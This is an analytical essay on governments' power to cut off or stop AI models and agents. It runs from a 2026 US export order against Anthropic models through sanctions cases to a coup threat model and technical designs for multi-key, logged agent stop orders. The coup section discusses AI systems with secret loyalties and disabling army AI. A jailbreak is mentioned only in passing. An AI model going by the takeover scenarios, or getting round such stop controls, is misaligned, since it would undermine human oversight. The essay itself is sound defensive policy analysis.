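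Kessler testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Commerce did not publish that evaluation. Four House members, two from each party, had asked for it on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They also asked who had run the tests, whether the department had tested rival models by the same standard, and when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic.

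Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, so officials had good reason to keep the details from the public. They could still have shown them to Anthropic in confidence, but Anthropic says that by the evening of the order it had received only verbal evidence. The evidence may have been good enough, but nobody outside the government could tell. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but the finding makes the department's silence harder to accept. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the order before Lutnick acted and did not need to.

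The order's scope is the hardest part to defend. It was meant to keep the models from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but it also barred the staff of allied governments and the engineers who might have fixed the jailbreak. It covered Mythos 5 even though the jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and vetted users. Doubts about that vetting might explain why Mythos 5 was included, but the government has not publicly made that case. The list of approved organisations in Lutnick's second letter suggests that a narrower order was possible. Such a list takes time to draw up, so the order's breadth is harder to justify in the second week than on the first night.

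The order lasted eighteen days, a reasonable time to investigate a jailbreak and to build and test a defence, but its open-ended terms were badly designed. The letter applied "until further notice", with no expiry date, and the House members had to ask what would persuade Commerce to lift it. The second letter reserved Lutnick's right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

An open-ended stop also gives bargaining power to whoever can lift it. Lutnick's second letter cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised earlier government access to its most capable models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Anthropic presents these promises as partly a continuation of earlier work, and some of them serve safety. The government has not disclosed whether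 it made any of them a condition of lifting the order. If it did, it used an order that began as protection against a jailbreak to obtain concessions.

### What happened to users and governments

The withdrawal affected many people, though there is little public evidence of how badly. Legion LegalTech's complaint called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The order affected Legion both as an American company and through its employees in Canada. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so deep dependence on it would be surprising, and a company suing for relief has reason to emphasise its losses. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could switch to an older one.

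The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Nolan's report of his remarks does not describe any harm to patients.

The loss of Mythos was probably more serious for foreign governments. Many allies had been relying on it to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The partial restoration on 26 June was for American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to its international partners. Just Security also points out that the order led an American company to disable a system US allies relied on, a week after a presidential memorandum had directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their people depended on.

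The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In the United States, another developer agreed to limit the release of its next models on 26 June. Mayer Brown reports that, at the government's request, the developer offered them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The developer was evidently OpenAI, since Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6.

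Foreign developers used the episode to promote their models as independent of the US government. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, based on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Japan, Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the American order. Their explanation is convincing for the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained in a day, so the order can at most have affected when and how Z.ai released it.

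## Off-switches as political leverage

Selective revocation means stopping some people's agents while keeping one's own running. A government that halted every agent in the country would disrupt its own tax office and anger its supporters. If it halted only the agents of an opposition party a week before an election, the party would have to check donations and schedule volunteers by hand, and the government would lose almost nothing.

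An off-switch that can single out one customer does less harm when engineers use it against a stolen agent, but it is also easier to use against an opponent. Governments have already chosen who may use particular AI models. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, the US Commerce Department listed the organisations that could regain access to one of the models.

### Why a threat can be enough

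Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, explain how a state can use a shared network to coerce others. Many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs come to handle much of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from it. It can also deny an adversary access to the network, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders.

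"Weaponized Interdependence" has two case studies, the internet and SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under European sanctions, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil. Model providers could become similar hubs, since many firms' agents depend on a few companies' models. Most of the leading providers are American, so the US government is best placed to use them as leverage.

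*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. A state may have that advantage even if it never cuts anyone off. Suppose an official threatens to halt a firm's AI agents, which would cost the firm $10 million, unless it drops a lawsuit worth $1 million to it. If the firm thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the official will carry out the threat, it does better to drop the lawsuit. The official then never has to halt the agents, and the public learns only that the firm dropped the lawsuit.

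A firm judges how likely an official is to carry out a shutdown threat partly by how much the shutdown would hurt the official. Halting one firm's agents would hurt the official less than halting every agent in the country, so the power to revoke selectively makes threats more credible and easier to carry out.

Successful threats leave little evidence, so counting how often AI agents are actually stopped will understate how much leverage the power to stop them gives its holder. But the lack of evidence also makes it easy to attribute any concession to a threat that nobody made.

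### What governments have done with the internet

Internet shutdowns provide the best record of how governments use an off-switch they already have. Governments license telecom companies and can often order them to disconnect people. Access Now, a digital rights group, leads a coalition that tracks these shutdowns and campaigns against them. Its count includes blocks on single platforms, such as Telegram, as well as total blackouts.

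*Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. The previous records were 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016, shutdowns were recorded in only 28 countries, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025*. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India had 65, together just over half the total. Pakistan had 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11.

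| Trigger | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 | Myanmar's army cut internet and phone lines in Tamu township during air strikes on nearby towns |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | Togo slowed the internet from 9 am to midnight every day for about two months |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Tanzania imposed a five-day national blackout during a deadly crackdown |
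| Exams | 11 | 6 | Iraq cut off the whole country 36 times between May and September |

Six of the shutdowns count as both election and protest shutdowns, and at least a third of the year's total fits none of the four categories.

The reasons governments give differ from these triggers. Outside India, where the law requires the authorities to publish shutdown orders, governments acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety. Yet most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. Russia has cited drone attacks, which Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) calls "alleged drone threats". That reason is at least plausible in a country at war, though it would not justify every shutdown that officials attribute to it.

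The exam shutdowns involve no emergency. Preventing cheating is a legitimate purpose, but disconnecting a whole country is far too broad a way to do it. Syria cut off the internet during exams under Bashar al-Assad, and the government that replaced his has continued to do so. An off-switch can therefore outlast the government that first used it, and the next government may treat its use as routine.

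The UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of internet access in 2016 (Internet Society, 2026), but the number of countries with shutdowns has nearly doubled since then.

Rosson and Anthonio rely on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, so their count will have missed some shutdowns. They also count each exam period once, so Iraq's 36 national cuts, and 16 more in its Kurdistan region, appear in the total as six shutdowns. The total is a better guide to how often governments decide to use the switch than to how long people spend offline.

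### How far this applies to AI

The shutdown record is fairly good evidence that some governments that can stop their opponents' AI agents will do so when those opponents most need to organise, and will call it a security measure. It does not support the stronger claim that every government with this power will abuse it. About three-quarters of the world's countries had no recorded shutdown in 2025, although many of them could presumably have ordered one. Courts, elections and a free press probably explain much of the difference, but a count of shutdowns cannot separate their effects.

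The comparison is weaker in other ways. Almost every government has authority over the telecom companies in its territory, but few have authority over a leading model provider. If Togo wanted to stop an opposition party's agents, it would probably have to block the connection to a foreign provider, which is just another internet shutdown. The United States and China, by contrast, could give orders to providers with customers all over the world. Internet shutdowns are rarely imposed across borders, and only 18 of the 313 came from outside the affected country or territory.

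Internet shutdowns are also blunt. A blackout in a city stops the police chief's relatives from calling home and shops from taking card payments, and that disruption gives the government a reason to hesitate. A model provider knows which customer holds each account, so a government that could give it orders could cut off chosen customers with much less disruption to everyone else.

Abuse would also be harder to detect. Researchers can detect a blackout from outside by measuring internet traffic, but nobody outside a model provider can count the accounts it has closed. However, losing an agent is usually much less serious than losing the internet. In Tamu, residents had come to treat a lost phone signal as a warning of an air strike. Most people who lost their AI agents today could still call for help.

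### The prosecutor's email account

Sanctions let a government cut off a person or company without operating a switch itself. The government names the target, and suppliers have to stop serving it or risk punishment.

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). A few months earlier, the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Americans who provide services to someone under these sanctions risk up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

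Accounts differ over who disconnected Khan. Quell (2025) reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that court staff had told the Associated Press that Microsoft cancelled his email address. Microsoft (2025) said in a statement to Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. But Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court.

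In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made the decision, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). An MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions and had cut Khan off. Milward answered "We did", but added that the court switches its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintains that the court decided which users had access.

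Some of this conflict is only apparent, because Microsoft's denial is about its service to the court, which did continue, while the court's staff were talking about one man's account. The public evidence does not establish who disabled that account. If the court did, the case is an even stronger example of leverage, because Washington would have got a foreign court to disconnect its own prosecutor without ordering it to.

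### Nayara Energy

The second case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian company that runs a large oil refinery in the west of the country. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns about 49% of Nayara. The European Union imposed sanctions on the company on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off email and other services for Nayara's staff.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted without notice even though it had paid for its licences, and argued that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored the services about a week after withdrawing them, while the European sanctions were still in force.

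The main dispute is whether Microsoft had to act. European sanctions do not generally bind an American company for business it does entirely outside Europe, but they do bind its European subsidiaries, and a cloud service may depend on both the parent company and its subsidiaries. Microsoft restored service quickly, which suggests that it had, or found, a lawful way to keep serving Nayara. If so, the original cut-off was probably overcompliance, where a company does more than the sanctions require because it fears the penalty for doing too little. Overcompliance extends a government's leverage to people the government never meant to reach, without making any official accountable for the effect on them.

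### How customers and governments responded

Both customers looked for other suppliers. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider. The ICC backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it, and confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German government. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* describes the switch as pre-emptive, because Washington was considering sanctions on the whole court.

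Leaving an American supplier takes a long time. JusticeInfo reports that the court was still working with Microsoft after the announcement. Its prosecutors also manage evidence with software from a Chicago company, and use AI to help sort information witnesses and others send in. By then the United States had imposed sanctions on eleven of the court's officials. Benjamin Thorne, who studies the prosecutor's office, said the sanctions had complicated its work without stopping it, but that sanctions on the whole court would "bring things to a halt".

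The US government has since prepared such sanctions, according to press reports summarised in Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*. They might include a transition period of six or seven months. The headline claim that Microsoft has already ended its cooperation is based on one defence lawyer quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS, and needs better evidence.

The Dutch government, as the court's host, has been talking to its suppliers to prevent overcompliance. When the British government was asked in June 2025 what the Khan case meant for its own use of Microsoft, it noted the company's denial and declined to comment further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

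At the February 2026 hearing, the British MP Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked who could be sure that the White House would not one day suspend cloud services as it now imposes tariffs. Milward replied that Microsoft was investing in resilience for its British customers, offered a version of its cloud that could run disconnected for a time, and was prepared to defend government customers in American courts. When another MP brought up Khan's email, Milward said that a company that started "willingly cutting off" its customers would not be in business for long.

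Milward's commercial argument is sound, but it doesn't address the MPs' worry that Microsoft could be forced to cut off service. A promise to go to court has some value against an unlawful order, but much less if the order is lawful or does its damage before a judge can hear the case. Software that runs without a connection is better protection, provided it can do the essential work.

An outage at Microsoft revived the issue in November 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science and Technology Committee, said that Britain's public services were hugely dependent on a few American technology providers. The government had been unable to tell the committee how much it was spending on IT or with whom, according to *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026). A government cannot judge how seriously to take a threat from a supplier, or from the supplier's government, if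 it does not know where it depends on that supplier.

### Disabling the people who would resist a coup

The gravest version of the worry is that someone could use revocation to help seize a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, do not make this argument, but they supply most of its premises. Their own concern is mainly with AI systems that obey one leader or have secret loyalties, and with leaders who have exclusive access to very powerful models. The argument about revocation runs as follows:

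1. Even dictators depend on many people. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse orders, and this limits what a ruler can do.
2. Competition will push armies and governments to give much of this work to AI systems.
3. If one AI developer gets far ahead, these institutions may all depend on it, which makes it a "single point of failure".
4. A usurper does not need to command most of a country's forces, only to keep the others from intervening. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.
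5. Someone who can withdraw AI systems from the officials, soldiers and watchdogs who would resist can therefore keep them from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues supply the first four premises. The fifth step is an inference, though they come close to making it. In one of their scenarios, a president hacks into the army's AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. They also note that a head of state might be able to stop military AI from opposing a coup without being able to take control of it. A head of state with the power to revoke these systems could disable them without hacking.

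History supports the first and fourth premises. The second is a forecast about AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025. The third depends on how the market develops. Several companies now offer strong models, which counts against it, but an army that has built its systems around one model cannot replace it quickly.

The power to revoke AI agents is less useful for seizing power than it may look, because it takes capabilities away from other people without giving the usurper any soldiers. The usurper still needs people to occupy the parliament building, and officials can still phone each other and crowds can still gather without AI agents. This objection is strong today, but it will weaken as institutions come to rely on agents.

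Revocation also takes far less technical skill than the methods that most worry Davidson and colleagues, such as building a secret loyalty into an army's robots. Someone with an administrator's password could suspend an electoral commission's account, using a suspected break-in as an excuse. If the commission used agents to check the count, a two-day suspension could give the losing candidate time to declare victory.

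### Using a stop against a usurper

The power to stop agents can also protect a state from a coup. If a president sent AI-controlled drones to surround parliament, legislators would want someone to be able to halt them. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing control of military AI so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Orders might need approval from several senior officials, with a possible veto for judges. They also recommend contracts that give both AI companies and governments the power to veto especially dangerous projects. Several institutions could likewise share the power to stop agents.

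A supplier has already used a selective stop to restrain an army. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to collect and analyse the content of millions of Palestinians' phone calls every day. That September, after starting a review, Microsoft disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for Israel's defence ministry, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). The stop was narrow and had a stated purpose, but it followed a press investigation, and one company made the decision alone. People who approve of that decision might object if a company used the same power against an army they supported.

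Dividing the power to shut down agents helps most against a usurper who acts alone. Suppose a president, a supreme court and a parliament each hold a key, and any two of them can order a shutdown (a simple form of k-of-n approval). The president cannot disable the court's agents alone, and the court and parliament together can halt the president's. But if the president's party controls parliament and puts loyalty to the president first, the president and parliament can halt the court's agents. Requiring all three keys would protect the court, but it would also let the president veto any shutdown of the president's own agents.

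Would-be autocrats often capture other institutions before they seize power outright, so the captured parliament is a realistic case. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They expect some to survive because other powerful people would lose from their removal and resist it. Such resistance is more likely if the safeguards are in place before anyone wants to remove them.

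### Rival suppliers

A customer that can switch suppliers is harder to threaten. In the lawsuit example, if a tested fallback cut the firm's loss from $10 million to $2 million, the firm would do better to refuse unless the chance of a stop was above 50%. If the fallback cut the loss to less than $1 million, the threat would be useless. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several independent developers, and they advise against merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They acknowledge that a single project might be easier to secure and reduce the pressure to race.

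Having several suppliers helps only if they don't all depend on the same company or government. Davidson and colleagues warn that several contractors may share one point of failure if they all build their systems with the same developer's AI. Sanctions can also affect every supplier in a country at once, which is why openDesk's German ownership matters to the ICC. Even an institution that ran an open-weight model on its own servers could be vulnerable if its chips needed licences from a foreign authority.

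A fallback must also start quickly enough. The ICC could spend months moving to new software because the United States had sanctioned individuals but only threatened the court itself. An electoral commission that lost its agents on the night of the count would have only hours to replace them.

Using this kind of leverage also tends to weaken it. Farrell and Newman warned of overuse in 2019, and the ICC began leaving Microsoft after losing one email account. A government that hopes to keep its influence for decades therefore has some reason for restraint, but someone attempting a coup has much less, because the shutdown only has to work once.

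## Technical checks on the power to revoke

Dividing the power to stop agents makes that power harder to seize or abuse, but it also makes a legitimate stop easier to block. How much easier depends on how many people must agree. Under k-of-n approval, an order takes effect only if at least k of the n keyholders approve it.

### How many keyholders should have to agree?

Suppose five people each hold a key to a revocation authority. In a given year, an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of each key. Each keyholder also has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the authority needs them. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes all the risks are independent.

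| Approvals needed | Chance that an attacker can forge a stop | Chance of a blocked stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

This example assumes that five people each hold a key, that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, that each person has a 10% chance of being unreachable, and that these events are independent. If one approval is enough to stop an agent, an attacker needs only one key, so the chance of a forged stop is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A rightful stop fails only if all five people are unreachable, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If all five must approve, an attacker needs every key, but one unreachable person can block a rightful stop. Requiring three of the five to approve looks like a good compromise, since the chance of a forged stop and the chance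 of a blocked one are then both below 1%.

An attacker who controls a key can also refuse to sign. Each keyholder would then be unavailable 14.5% of the time, and the chance that a stop is blocked under the three-of-five rule would rise from 0.86% to 2.4%.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) presents software with a similar rule for restarting a halted agent. The software compiles a record of the halt, and each keyholder signs that record together with the decision, so nobody can alter either one unnoticed. It also rejects reused approvals and counts two signatures from the same person as one. With two approvals required, it rejected all 2,000 attempts that used a single stolen key. This test shows that the code works, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal a second key. Fernandez also notes that a keyholder can sign a malicious decision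 with a valid key, though the signature will show who did it.

Requiring several approvals is also weak protection against false evidence. If all the keyholders read the same faked log, even honest ones may approve a wrongful stop. At least one keyholder should check the evidence against a separate source.

### The Ronin bridge theft

In March 2022, thieves stole cryptocurrency worth more than $625 million, by White's estimate, from the Ronin bridge, which moved funds between two blockchains. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approved transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, ran four of the nine. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that access to reach all four.

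The attackers got the fifth signature by using a permission that nobody had revoked. Axie DAO, a community organisation, ran another of the validators. In November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but the permission stayed in place. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days after it happened, when a user could not withdraw funds.

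Shared control made an attack much more likely to succeed. At the invented 5% risk per key, an attacker would have had about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting five keys from nine independent validators. With four of the keys on one company's network, the chance would have risen to about 1 in 90, and once that network could also obtain the fifth signature, to 1 in 20, the same as for a single key.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the small number of validators, and Ronin planned to expand to 21 and eventually to more than 100. More validators help only if separate organisations run them on separate systems. Ronin also raised the number of validators that must approve a withdrawal from five of nine to eight. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind or got stuck. If each validator were independently unavailable 10% of the time, fewer than eight would be available 23% of the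 time. Withdrawals can usually wait until enough validators are working, but an urgent order to stop an AI agent cannot.

### The keys to the internet's root

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A signing key at its root lets computers check that the addresses they receive are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps this key at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia, on devices that never connect to a network.

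Using the root zone's key-signing key requires three of a site's seven officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN or the companies that help it run the root zone. The seven officers for the Virginia site come from seven countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Another seven people each hold a share of a recovery key. Any five shares are enough to reconstruct it, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have theirs.

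The officers hold physical keys to boxes of equipment, while ICANN's staff do the signing from a script, on a livestream, with the officers watching. The policy publishes the smartcards' PIN, 11223344, so security depends on locks and witnesses rather than a secret PIN. Thieves could not have stolen this key by phishing one employee, as the Ronin thieves did.

The officers share at least one risk, because both sites are in the United States. A keyholder warns in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that government action could keep foreign officers from reaching the sites.

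The ceremonies are also slow. In February 2020 a safe's lock failed, and a locksmith spent two full working days drilling it out (The Register, 2020). The ceremony took place about three days late. That April, during the pandemic, four officers sent their keys to staff who acted for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. This was sensible in the circumstances, but it temporarily gave staff the control that the rules were meant to deny them.

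Neither problem interrupted the domain name system, because each ceremony prepares signatures months in advance. A revocation authority cannot prepare stop orders in advance for unknown emergencies, but it could hold a ceremony every three months to approve the keys that its duty officers use for stop orders. If a thief stole one of those keys, the authority could replace it without changing the root key that every booking service relies on.

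### Limits on each order

Even honest keyholders can approve a bad order, so orders also need limits. The services that carry out stops should enforce these limits, because an intruder in the authority's systems could switch off any limit enforced only there.

A service should check both who sent an order and whether they had the right to give it. Suppose a hotel chain's administrator has a genuine key for stopping the chain's own agents. If a booking service checks only the signature, someone who steals that key could stop Atlas too. Microsoft's 2023 breach involved a similar failure, in which attackers used a key meant for consumer accounts to get into business ones. To prevent this, the service needs an up-to-date list of who may stop which agents. An outdated entry can let an attacker in, as happened at Ronin, and a missing entry can block a rightful order from a new administrator.

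Limiting the scope of an order reduces the harm from a wrongful stop, whatever its cause. For example, an order could withdraw Haven's permission to pay for rooms without affecting the rest of the firm's account. But a narrow order also increases the risk of a missed stop. If thieves have copied Skyway's token as well, an order that covers only Haven leaves them free to use it.

Limiting how many agents can be stopped in a given time guards against mass attacks. Anderson and Fuloria proposed a similar limit on takeovers to protect electricity meters. If each key could stop at most 1,000 agents an hour, a thief with one key would need almost six weeks to stop a million. A legitimate mass shutdown would be just as slow, so the authority would need a way to lift the cap, perhaps with three of five approvals. The cap should also count sub-agents, because an order to stop one agent might halt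 hundreds below it.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a way to enforce such limits on payments. Several parties hold shares of a signing key, and one of them is an automated service that signs only payments that follow the rules. A similar service could withhold approval from a stop order that covers too many agents. However, if its approval were compulsory, a fault in the service would block every stop.

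The authority can also remove an agent's permissions in stages. It might cut Atlas's spending limit to zero, then block new bookings, and shut the agent down only after someone has completed or cancelled the trips under way. Somebody may catch a wrongful order before the last stage, and even if the order is justified, travellers are less likely to be left with flights but no hotel. The delay also gives a harmful agent more time to do damage, so the authority should remove the most dangerous permissions first.

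A stop that expires automatically will not stay in force just because someone forgot to lift it. Automatic expiry works best if each service stores when the agent may resume, because then nobody has to lift the stop. But a dangerous agent may resume if a keyholder forgets to renew the stop or an attacker blocks the renewal.

Regular drills probably take the fewest resources of these checks. In the five-keyholder example, suppose drills cut the chance that a keyholder is unreachable from 10% to 2%. The chance of a blocked stop under the three-of-five rule then falls from 0.86% to 0.008%, without raising the risk of a forged stop. ICANN's staff get similar practice because they hold about four ceremonies a year. Lewellen describes software that lets Optimism, a blockchain network, remove inactive members of its security council. Drills take up keyholders' time. They can also go wrong, so an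 authority should practise on test agents.

### Public logs

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an authority is stopping one political party's agents more than another's. A public log of stop orders would help, and websites already have a comparable system, Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts. Chrome and Firefox require certificates to be in the logs, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, and Safari requires receipts too. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

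Booking services could similarly ignore any stop order that lacks a receipt from a public log. Someone with a stolen key would then have to publish the forged order, and a government could not secretly use the authority to halt its opponents' agents. The log would expose a wrongful stop but would not prevent it.

Logs also help only if people read them. Red Sift, which sells security monitoring, describes a certificate used, allegedly by German law enforcement, to intercept traffic to the messaging service jabber.ru. The certificate was in the logs, but nobody was checking them. Too many alerts can also lead people to ignore them. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* quotes a customer who had turned off alerts because nearly all of them were about routine renewals. A revocation authority should therefore separate emergency stops from the many revocations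 that only mark the end of a task.

A compulsory log can also fail. According to agwa.name, Google added two of its new logs to Chrome 40 days late because someone set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. Some certificate authorities used logs that not every browser had approved yet, so they issued certificates that did not work. A similar mistake at a revocation authority could block legitimate stops. It would be safer to let a short pause take effect immediately and require a receipt within an hour.

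Publishing an order might also warn other suspects or embarrass an innocent firm. The authority could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the order, then publish the full text later. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the order, but anyone could later use it to check that nobody had changed the text.

### Moving the power to a shared ledger

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the central authority with a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. The ledger would record each agent's owner and permissions. Before an agent acts, a program on the ledger would check that the owner has not revoked its permission. No single registry operator could then silently discard a revocation, as long as fewer than a third of the computers are faulty or hostile.

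Records on the ledger take time to become final. In Ramil and colleagues' example of a trading agent, the ledger adds a block of records every 12 seconds, and a revocation becomes final after about 20 blocks, or four minutes. Trades above $10,000 must therefore wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, so that the agent's owner has time to cancel them.

Alice can be sure of stopping the trade only if she sends the revocation within about the first nine of the 13 minutes, because it has to become final before the trade goes ahead. In their formal proof, Ramil and colleagues treat a revocation at any point in the wait as early enough, but they acknowledge in their example that a late one may not become final in time. Smaller trades do not have to wait at all. With these settings, a thief could spend Atlas's entire $5,000 budget before a revocation became final.

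To avoid delaying every action, Ramil and colleagues let services store the result of a check for a short time and learn of any revocation through a message. This brings back the problem of blocked messages.

Control of a ledger can also be concentrated, as when one company ran four of the nine validators on the Ronin blockchain. In Ramil and colleagues' design, outside issuers such as auditors and model vendors still vouch for agents, and services may turn away an agent without credentials from these issuers. The program can block only actions that go through the ledger, so an agent with an ordinary email password could keep sending messages.

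The design protects Alice from a company or government that wants to revoke the agent's permission against her wishes. But it also means that nobody else can revoke the permission if Alice is a criminal or has lost her key. A ledger is therefore a reasonable way to record and publish revocations, but a poor substitute for an authority that has to stop agents whose owners will not cooperate.

### A fast pause and a slower revocation

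Even organisations built on blockchains have given small committees emergency powers. Lido's *GateSeal* describes how the cryptocurrency service lets a committee pause withdrawals immediately, because an ordinary vote may take several days. The committee can use each such power only once, for at most 14 days, and loses it within a year if unused. A hijacked committee could therefore block withdrawals for two weeks at most, and a vote could end the pause sooner.

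ZKsync, a blockchain network, also bases the number of approvals required on the length of the stop. Its 12-member security council can freeze the network for up to 12 hours with one to nine approvals, depending on an adjustable threshold, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2024). A freeze of up to seven days requires nine approvals.

A revocation authority for agents could use a similar arrangement. In the following version, the five keyholders work for separate organisations and keep their keys on separate systems.

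| Order | Approvals | Longest duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 of 5 | 24 hours in any 30 days | 1,000 agents per key per day, including sub-agents |
| Further pause | 2 of 5 | 72 more hours in the same 30 days | Agents that a keyholder has already paused |
| Lasting revocation | 3 of 5 | Until three keyholders reverse it | Agents that the order names |

The time limits apply to each agent, whoever orders the pause. A pause suspends an agent's credentials but cannot erase them or the agent's settings, so it is easy to undo. Three keyholders can end a pause early, and every order goes into a public log.

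**A forged stop.** In the example above, an attacker has a 22.6% chance each year of being able to forge a pause, but only a 0.12% chance for a lasting revocation. Suppose that halting an agent costs its deployer $2,000 a day. Pausing 1,000 agents for one day costs $2 million, and revoking them costs $60 million if the revocation takes 30 days to reverse. The expected cost of forged stops is about $0.5 million a year, compared with $13.6 million if one key were enough for a lasting revocation. This assumes that the authority replaces a stolen key after its first misuse, because otherwise the thief could pause another 1,000 agents every day.

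An attacker could also forge a pause to use up the 24 hours, then attack once the agent resumes. Two keyholders could still pause the agent again, and the chance that too few are reachable is only 0.05%.

A justified pause fails only if all five keyholders are unreachable, which has a 0.001% chance. Once the pause begins, the keyholders have a day to gather three approvals for a lasting revocation. An attacker might try to keep three of them offline until the pause ends, but the other two could extend it to four days in total, which should be enough time to reach or replace a missing colleague.

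None of this helps if the order never reaches the hotel's booking service. The authority would still need short-lived credentials, proof that each service is rejecting the agent, and defences against a compromised registry. A human keyholder may also be too slow. According to Blycha and colleagues, NVIDIA says its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted boundary. An automatic monitor like this could order the first pause, since the 24-hour limit also restricts the harm from a false alarm.

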